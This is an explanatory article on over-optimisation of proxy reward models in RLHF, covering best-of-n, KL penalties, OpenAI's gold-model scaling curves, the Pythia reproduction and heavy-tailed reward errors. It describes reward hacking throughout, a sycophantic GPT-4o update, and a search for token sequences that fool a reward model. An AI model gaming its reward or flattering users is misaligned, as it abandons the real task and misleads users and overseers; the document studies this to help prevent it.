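# Over-optimisation of proxy reward models in small language model experiments

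## What over-optimisation is and how small models are used to study it

Over-optimisation is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model against an imperfect measure of quality. People cannot grade every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to predict people's judgements and then tune the language model to score well with it. Because the predictions are only approximate, higher scores go with better answers only up to a point. Training beyond that point is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A closely related term, reward hacking, refers to the language model exploiting particular errors in the score.

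Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, and Lambert (2025) distinguishes the two in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An over-optimised model gets higher scores even on fresh prompts, but the score no longer tracks what people care about. Detecting over-optimisation therefore requires a second, better measure of quality, because scoring held-out prompts with the same reward model does not reveal it.

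Over-optimisation has also affected commercial products. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model that endorsed almost anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards, while the company's offline benchmarks looked good. Outsiders can seldom rerun the training of such models, so most of the public evidence comes from open models of roughly 10 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which a university group can train many times.

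### The training pipeline

The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model example prompts with good responses and adjust its weights to make those responses more probable. This produces the starting model for reinforcement learning.

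The next step is to collect preference pairs. For each pair, the starting model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a judge marks the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid people to judge summaries of Reddit posts this way, and much of the later experimental work follows their design.

The pairs serve to train a proxy reward model. Developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that picks the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together. To fit that number to the judgements they use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It gives each contestant a positive strength and sets its chance of winning at its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength of a response is e raised to its score r, the chance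 that response A beats response B on prompt x becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs in which the judge chose A:

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If A scores one point higher, the chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. If A scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference between the scores affects the loss, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged. A raw reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and researchers have to put different reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

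The last step is to optimise against the proxy, by selection or by further training.

### Best-of-n, with a worked example

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimise against a proxy reward model than reinforcement learning. The model generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without any change to its weights. *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions using a web browser, used best-of-n with 4, 16 or 64 samples as an alternative to reinforcement learning. This required more computation at answering time but less in training.

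Over-optimisation can arise from selection alone, as in this invented example. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the starting model has only six possible responses. The gold score in the table represents true quality.

| Response | Share of samples | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Explains how to fry an egg | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| B. Remarks that it depends | 25% | 1 | 1 |
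| C. Gives a range too wide to be useful | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| D. Gives the right time | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| E. Gives the right time and explains how to cool the egg | 9% | 4 | 4 |
| F. Gives a wrong time, under headings, with a confident summary | 1% | 6 | 1 |

The proxy is exactly right about five responses. Its one error concerns a response that the starting model writes once in a hundred tries.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how often best-of-n returns each response. It is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than that response, raised to the power n, minus the chance that a single sample scores strictly lower, also raised to the power n. For E this is 0.99ⁿ − 0.90ⁿ, and for F it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Weighting the scores by these chances gives the following averages.

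| n | Chance of choosing F | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.77 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 4% | 3.14 | 2.94 |
| 16 | 15% | 4.11 | 3.37 |
| 64 | 47% | 4.95 | 2.58 |
| 256 | 92% | 5.85 | 1.23 |

At first, increasing n mostly replaces A, B and C with D and E, and quality rises. The gold score peaks at n = 14. After that, the ordinary responses offer little further improvement, and each extra sample mainly adds another chance of drawing F. By n = 256, the chosen response is worse on average than a single unselected sample. The proxy score rises with n throughout the table, so a developer who had only that score would choose the largest n available.

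### Measuring how far a policy has moved

For best-of-n, the number n is a natural measure of how hard one has optimised. Reinforcement learning has no n. Researchers therefore describe both methods by their effect on the model's outputs, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π for the policy, the language model under optimisation, and π₀ for the starting model. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), over responses y that the policy writes to prompt x.

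The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows large when the policy often writes things that the starting model would almost never have written. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a way to interpret its size. If one samples from a model until a response falls into some chosen set, the divergence equals minus the logarithm of the chance that a single sample falls into it. If that chance is one in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

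For best-of-n there is a formula that needs only n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model, rank all possible responses by proxy score and let u, between 0 and 1, be a response's position in that ranking. For a single sample, u is uniform. The largest u among n independent samples has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of a response at position u by that factor. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under the new distribution, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 nats at n = 16, 4.5 at n = 256 and 8.4 at n = 12,500. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

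The derivation treats responses as a continuum, so no response ever turns up twice. A real sampler has a finite list of possible outputs, and Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is then an upper bound on the true divergence. In the egg example the true values are 1.7 nats at n = 16 and 4.2 at n = 256, a little below the formula. At n = 12,500 the formula gives 8.4, but the true value cannot exceed 4.6, because best-of-n returns F almost every time and the starting model wrote F once in a hundred. The bound is close when the probability of any single response is tiny compared with 1/n². Paragraph-length answers sampled with ordinary randomness should easily meet that condition, but one-word answers may not.

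### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy writes responses, the proxy scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Most of the experiments use one of these algorithms:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the reward and reinforces whatever earns more than the prediction. It also removes the incentive to change any word's probability by more than a set proportion in one round.
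- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) sets out for language models, needs no prediction network. It draws several responses to one prompt and compares each reward with the average reward of the others.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each response with the average of its whole group and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division, and Lambert shows that its comparison is then the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor.

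An error in the proxy can do harm through these comparisons. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) stress the sign of the comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the proxy wrongly places a poor response above its group's average, the update makes that response more common instead of rarer. An error that leaves every response on the correct side of the average matters much less. Their method assumes that sign errors of this kind are a frequent cause of reward hacking, but the algebra does not prove this.

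Left to itself, the policy can drift a long way from the starting model, into kinds of text for which the reward model had no training examples. The common safeguard is a KL penalty. The policy then maximises

average proxy score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the weight β sets the price of drift. In practice the training program subtracts β times log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) from the reward of each response. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained.

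The penalised problem has an exact solution. Under the ideal policy, each response's probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. For the six egg responses, the average gold score under this policy is 2.40 at β = 2, 2.56 at β = 1 and 1.49 at β = 0.5. The score therefore rises and then falls as the penalty weakens, as it did when n grew. Actual training only approaches the ideal policy, and how closely depends on the algorithm, its settings and the number of steps.

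### Why a model takes the place of people

The egg example came with a gold score for every response. With real text, people would have to provide those scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* why this is so expensive. Estimating preferences accurately takes many labels, the differences being measured are often small, and a curve requires measurements at many points. They replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, and most later experiments have done the same.

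The gold model labels the preference pairs used to train the proxy, and later scores the policy's outputs so that researchers can see whether quality is still rising. The policy never trains on the gold scores. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the size gap as a way to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a limited network to capture.

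A gold model labels responses consistently, whereas people disagree with one another, so experimenters who want realistic labels have to add disagreement. Coste and colleagues did this by reversing a quarter of the labels in some of their runs. A gold model also has weaknesses, and a response that exploits a weakness it shares with the proxy will score well. These experiments therefore measure how one learned model's scores diverge from another's. This helps explain how over-optimisation happens, but quality as judged by people may start to fall at a different point.

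### Why the models are small

The first reason to use small models is that these experiments take a lot of computing. Coste and colleagues drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, and generating and scoring them took about 700 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors. One large batch of samples is enough to estimate the best-of-n result for every smaller n, because the expected result for, say, n = 16 is an average over all the ways of picking 16 responses from the batch. Reinforcement learning has no such shortcut, because every new setting requires a new training run.

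Small-model runs are also cheap enough to repeat. Researchers cannot tell a real effect from an accident of one run if they have only a single curve, which may be all the budget allows with a very large model. Access to the weights also matters, because without them an outsider generally cannot replace the output layer with a reward layer, restart from exactly the same model with one thing changed, or get the probabilities needed to calculate the KL divergence.

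Five model families supply most of the material:

- Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, is a suite running from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, built for research on how models train.
- T5, from Google, reads its input with one half of the network and writes its output with the other; the remaining families use a single stack for both.
- Qwen is the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba.
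- Llama is Meta's family, and its smaller members have about 1 to 8 billion parameters.
- OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and code along with the weights.

The prompts and preferences come mainly from three datasets:

- TL;DR consists of Reddit posts with summaries by their own authors; Stiennon and colleagues filtered it to 123,169 posts and released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries.
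- AlpacaFarm offers 52,000 instructions, divided up for the successive stages of RLHF, together with human preference labels.
- UltraFeedback is a broad collection of prompts with several models' responses to each and ratings by an AI judge.

### What the experimenter has to choose

Two experiments can follow the same pipeline and still differ in ways that affect the outcome. The difference that is easiest to overlook is the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Pretraining, reward-model training and policy training each have their own seed. Researchers who download a pretrained model also take on the effects of its pretraining seed. In Coste and colleagues' setup, the reward-model seed determines the initial values of the new scoring layer and the order of the training pairs, while the data and all other settings stay the same. The policy-training seed affects which responses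 the policy samples, and therefore how it is updated.

The starting model is harder to vary on its own because it tends to be used in several parts of an experiment. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, the supervised model initialised both the policy and the reward model, generated many of the summaries that people compared, and was the reference for the KL penalty. Replacing it may therefore also change the preference data and the proxy. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) kept the data separate from the policy. They used starting models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families to generate responses to the same 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, pooled the resulting 111,515 pairs, and drew the training data for every proxy from that pool.

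Researchers must also choose the number of preference pairs, the source of the responses and the share of wrong labels. More pairs normally make a proxy more accurate, but one model family may learn more than another from the same data, which makes families hard to compare. In one part of their experiment, Wang and colleagues therefore gave the Qwen proxies fewer pairs, so that their accuracy on unseen pairs roughly matched that of the other proxies.

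The choice of gold model determines what counts as quality. Many experiments use only one, so a reader cannot tell whether a measured decline in quality is real or a quirk of that model. Wang and colleagues instead averaged two gold models, one built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and the other on a Llama model of the same size, and checked the average against judges from unrelated model families.

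## The first measured curves: OpenAI's gold-model experiment

In October 2022 Gao and colleagues published the first careful measurements of how gold reward rises and then falls under optimisation. Their experiment at OpenAI used closed models from the GPT-3 family, so outsiders could not repeat it exactly. Coste and colleagues later rebuilt it on open Pythia models, and much of the small-model work since has borrowed its design or equations.

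Stiennon and colleagues had measured an earlier curve in 2020 using human judges. They trained a series of summarisation policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked people to compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a gold model, which let them measure many curves and vary one factor at a time.

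### How the experiment worked

The prompts came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and covered many kinds of task. The policies had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters and began from supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations. The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the same project. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team left out two smaller proxies because they did hardly better than chance.

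The team produced 100,000 preference pairs and held back a tenth of them to test the proxies. They always labelled the response with the higher gold score "better", so the labels had no noise. They had also tried drawing each label at random, with probabilities based on the gold model's confidence, but this gave noisier results.

The researchers then optimised against the proxies using best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, and PPO. They included a KL penalty in only one set of PPO runs. Because raw rewards have no common zero, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting model averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

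The published curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can look very different from the average. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
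| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the right answer, but larger samples replaced it with wrong answers that had higher proxy scores. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scores the pothole slightly above the sponge.

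### Two equations for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For small changes to a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so its root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two equations fitted the averaged curves well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

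In the best-of-n equation, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β sets how fast that gain falls as distance increases. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and must be estimated from data separately for each method.

The team found these forms by trial and error, but the best-of-n equation also predicted new data well. They chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning equation cannot be right close to the starting model, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the altered equation extrapolated much worse. The team found no satisfactory equation for the proxy scores, although these looked nearly straight when plotted against d.

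The position of the peak follows from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which gives

d* = α/(2β), with a peak gold reward of α²/(4β).

(A caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with a peak gold reward of βd*.

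The height is simple because log d* equals α/β − 1, which reduces the bracket in the original equation to β.

If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n (values invented for illustration), the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 nats. The best-of-n formula for KL divergence then gives an n of about 1,400.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
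| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Best-of-n achieves 94% of the best possible gain in gold reward with 100 samples, and at 60,000 samples it has lost only 7% of that gain. The gold reward would not fall back to zero until about 200 billion samples. With coefficients like these, over-optimising by best-of-n mostly wastes compute.

Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point, and its peak is harder to predict because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 (again an invented value), the peak is at 7.4 nats if β is 0.5 and at 20 nats if β is 0.4, so a modest error in estimating β causes a large error in the predicted stopping point.

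The second equation also yields a prediction about retraining the proxy along the way. Suppose developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Splitting the run into k rounds thus adds βd log k to the gold reward. Gao and colleagues deduced this from their equation but did not test it. They expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.

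### What changed the curves and what did not

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training pairs, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α fit every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. One can therefore estimate the peak for a larger proxy from measurements of a few small ones.

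That trend may make the largest proxies look better than they are. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues add that a gold-model experiment gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy gets closer in size to the gold model. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated, in which case the gold score does not reveal the mistakes they share.

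More preference data also helped, but only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to the chance-level loss of 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, one pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss on unseen pairs to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which uses as many training examples as four passes through 2,000, brought it to 0.655. Longer training therefore could not make up for a lack of distinct comparisons. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although the team had seen otherwise in other internal work.

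Gao and colleagues found no clean equation for how the coefficients changed with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on unseen pairs would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. They compared the loss with the gold reward at n = 1,000, averaging most points over several seeds, and called the support for this idea weak.

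The larger policy did not over-optimise noticeably sooner than the smaller one. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. The team saw a similar pattern when they repeated the comparison with a much larger proxy, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

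The result on the KL penalty is the most surprising, because developers add the penalty partly to guard against a faulty reward. In these runs, the penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given divergence but not the gold reward. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same gold curve, where an unpenalised run could have been stopped instead. In a forum discussion under a summary by the paper's lead author (posting as leogao), the team said they had inferred this from the overlap of the plotted curves. They trusted it less than their other results because it was sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat restrained.

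### Why KL divergence cannot compare different optimisers

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n did to reach the same gold reward, and also to over-optimise by the same amount. Best-of-n picks from the starting model's own outputs, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, builds each update on the previous one, and without a penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

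Divergence also counts changes that have nothing to do with reward. If training changes a policy's punctuation in a way that affects neither reward model's score, the policy moves away from the starting model even though nothing has been optimised. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. A statement such as "quality peaked at 10 nats" is therefore useful only for comparing runs of the same method. OpenAI had reported a figure of about 10 nats for reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation, and best-of-n would need roughly 60,000 samples to move as far from the starting model.

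The formula may overestimate the best-of-n distances at n = 60,000. Beirami and colleagues can guarantee that it is close only when individual answers are rare enough, and short answers such as "A sponge" are probably too common.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. However, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score to match the early gains of best-of-n, and its gold reward eventually peaked higher.

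### Regressional Goodhart: a shortfall without a decline

The equations describe the curves without explaining them. For an explanation, Gao and colleagues turned to Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, who distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can fail:

- Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure is the goal plus some noise, so that choosing high scores also means choosing lucky noise.
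- Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the measure and the goal went together.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal share a cause. Informative answers may be both longer and better, for example, but padding an answer does not improve it.
- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the system under optimisation deliberately manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak for this.

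Regressional Goodhart can be worked out exactly. Let X be the gold score of a response and Z an independent error, so that the proxy score is X + Z. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold score of a response with proxy score s is

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

This is the standard formula for predicting one normal variable from another. The slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the predictor. The covariance of X with X + Z is Var(X) because the error is independent. The slope lies between 0 and 1, so the formula shrinks every proxy score towards the average.

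Suppose gold scores and errors both have mean 0 and variance 1. The fraction is then one half. A response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2, and the other two points are luck. Best-of-n gives these averages:

| n | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The proxy overstates the improvement by a factor of two at every n, but increasing n always helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Halving every score would make the predicted improvement accurate, and best-of-n would still choose the same responses.

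The formula also explains part of the fitted equation. The best of n normal scores lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n. Both curves in this example therefore rise almost in proportion to d, with a slope of about 2 for the proxy and about 1 for the gold reward. The gold curve corresponds to α = 1 and β = 0. Gao and colleagues accordingly interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. With normal noise alone, however, β would be zero and the gold reward would never decline.

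### What it takes for quality to fall

Best-of-n selects a response using only the proxy score. For a given prompt, let m(s) be the average gold score of the starting model's responses with proxy score s. A larger n shifts the choice towards higher proxy scores, so the average gold reward can fall only if m(s) falls somewhere. In the boiled-egg example, m(s) rises from 0 to 4 over the first five responses, then drops to 1 at the highest proxy score, which belongs to the confident wrong answer.

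The same argument applies to the ideal policy under a KL penalty, because that policy also reweights responses by proxy score alone. Reinforcement learning in practice can fail in additional ways, because an update may change the relative probabilities of responses with the same proxy score.

An error in the proxy does not by itself make m(s) fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every gold score, so that every score is wrong but the ranking of responses is still correct. Wahi also reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the gold reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

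In their 2022 preprint, Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, and interpreted β as a sign of how much of this effect occurred. The proxy learns from responses typical of the starting model. If the longer ones are always better, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any it trained on. On this reading, β falls as proxies grow because larger proxies score unfamiliar text more accurately.

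The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, since nobody measured how far the winning responses lay outside the proxy's training data or whether the errors were larger there. The conference version omits the passage and keeps only the more modest conclusion that either the noise breaks the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is present. A reader objected online that such effects need not separate neatly into the terms of an equation. Gao and colleagues replied that the simple noise case could be separated cleanly, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry".

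### Heavy-tailed errors

Noise that breaks the assumptions could cause a decline even without unfamiliar text. Normally distributed errors are almost never enormous, so a very high proxy score usually requires a good response as well as a lucky error. If enormous errors are more common, a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary response with one huge error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, so m(s) starts to fall.

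Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how such errors affect the KL penalty. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Their main theorem is that if a starting model's responses have heavy-tailed proxy rewards, then for any average proxy reward and any KL divergence above zero, some policy achieves that reward while staying within that divergence of the starting model.

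In an invented example, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. One response in a billion then earns more than 1,000, and such responses average 1,500. A policy that writes them once in a hundred times and otherwise behaves as before raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original policy. A policy that instead writes responses with rewards above 100,000 once in ten thousand times also raises the average by about 15, but its divergence is only 0.002 nats. Higher thresholds can give the same gain with even less divergence. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, a gain of 10 obtained in this way would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

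Nearly all of this policy's responses are the same as the starting model's, so if quality is light-tailed, average quality barely changes, however high the proxy reward goes. Kwa and colleagues call this lack of improvement catastrophic Goodhart, although the answers need not get worse. A KL penalty cannot exclude such a policy, because its divergence is close to zero. The theorem does not show that training would find one, and Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together in practice.

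They also proved that optimisation does not fail in the long run if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed but has no upper limit. Under these conditions, the ideal policy's true quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, though consistent with a light tail.

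Random samples seldom reach the far tail, so the team also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly, using a technique developed for attacking chatbots. The best sequence they found was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from that model, for a gain in average reward of about 0.02. Neither test found anything close to what the theorem requires, which is enormous rewards at a small KL divergence. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the distribution of rewards is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

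If reward models have light-tailed errors, and such errors are harmless in the long run when they are independent of the gold score, Gao and colleagues should not have seen a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent. A variation on one of their examples shows how dependent errors can cause a decline, even when they are normal and average zero at every gold score. Let gold scores be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Responses with gold scores between −1 and 1 receive an error with variance 4, and the proxy scores all other responses exactly right. The expected gold score is then 0.88 at a proxy score of 2, 0.45 at 3 and 0.29 at 4. It falls because only middling responses can have large errors, so they make up a growing share of responses as the proxy score rises. At still higher proxy scores the expected gold score slowly recovers, but it never exceeds 1.

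*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) later formalised Goodhart's law without the independence assumption. Kwa and colleagues allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors after all, or that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open reward models. The choice of remedy depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it would not fix a proxy that ranks confident mistakes above good answers.

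## An open reproduction on Pythia, with noisy labels and ensembles

In October 2023, Coste and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge and University College London, rebuilt OpenAI's experiment to test whether gold reward would rise and fall in the same way on open models, and whether a policy would over-optimise less if its reward came from an ensemble of proxies. They also released their code, starting models, preference pairs and gold-scored responses, which later small-model studies have drawn on heavily. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) follows their recipe for fine-tuning the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) builds some of its proxies on their 70-million-parameter model and uses the same gold model.

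### The rebuilt experiment

| | OpenAI's experiment | Pythia reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | GPT-3 family, 1.2 or 6 billion parameters | Pythia, 1.4 billion |
| Proxies | 3 million to 3 billion | 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion |
| Gold model | 6 billion | 7 billion |
| Training pairs | Up to 90,000 | Up to 46,000 |
| Labels | Clean | Clean, or with 25% reversed |
| Best-of-n | n up to 60,000 | n up to 12,500 |
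| PPO | Mostly without a KL penalty | 3,000 steps, with and without a KL penalty |

The gold model is the reward model that AlpacaFarm's developers trained on human preferences. Coste and colleagues first fine-tuned both the policy and the proxies on 10,000 instructions with demonstrations by an OpenAI model. The policy then wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. They trained each proxy for five passes through these pairs. The proxies then picked the better response in 60% to 75% of unseen pairs.

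The proxies have unusual sizes because they lack Pythia's output layer, which holds weights for every token in the vocabulary. Removing this layer halves the size of a 14-million-parameter model but barely changes that of a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

### Why a quarter of the labels were wrong

The reversed labels imitate disagreement among human annotators, who typically agree with one another on only 60% to 75% of pairs. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *AlpacaFarm* to simulate human feedback cheaply while reproducing its side effects.

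Dubois and colleagues trained policies on real human preferences and saw win rates rise and then fall as optimisation continued. When the labels came from a single GPT-4 prompt, win rates kept rising, although GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did (65% against 66%). Randomly reversing some of the labels brought the decline back. The team tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of them, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate at which best-of-n over-optimised. That rate is close to human disagreement, but because it was also chosen to produce over-optimisation, the size of the decline in noisy runs is weak evidence about how large the decline would be with human labels.

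Random reversals also differ from human disagreement because they affect obvious choices as often as close ones, whereas people presumably disagree most about close ones. If the gold model scores A higher than B, a noisy label matches that ranking 75% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss for that pair, averaged over possible labels, is lowest when the proxy also gives A a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1. With clean labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Noise therefore tends to compress the proxy's scores as well as make its ranking less accurate.

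### What reappeared, and what was harder to see

With noisy labels, the best-of-n results followed the same trends as OpenAI's. Gold scores were higher with larger proxies and with more preference pairs. PPO results depended on the amount of data in a similar way, and over-optimisation grew as training continued. Coste and colleagues call this a qualitative reproduction. They compared the shapes of the curves and did not estimate new coefficients for OpenAI's equations.

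Over-optimisation was harder to observe under best-of-n at the values of n the team could feasibly use, so they used noisy labels for this comparison. Their largest n reached only 8.4 nats, against OpenAI's 10. With the invented coefficients used earlier for the best-of-n equation (α = 1 and β = 0.2), the gold reward peaks at about 1,400 samples and is still less than 3% below that peak at 12,500. A nearly flat curve from clean labels is therefore compatible with OpenAI's equation, but it cannot confirm the later decline.

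### What a reward-model seed changes

The five proxies in each ensemble are trained on the same labels, including the wrong ones. They differ only in the reward-model seed, which sets the scoring layer's initial weights and the order of the pairs. The documentation for the team's code, *llm optimization*, describes changing this seed as a way to create new ensemble members.

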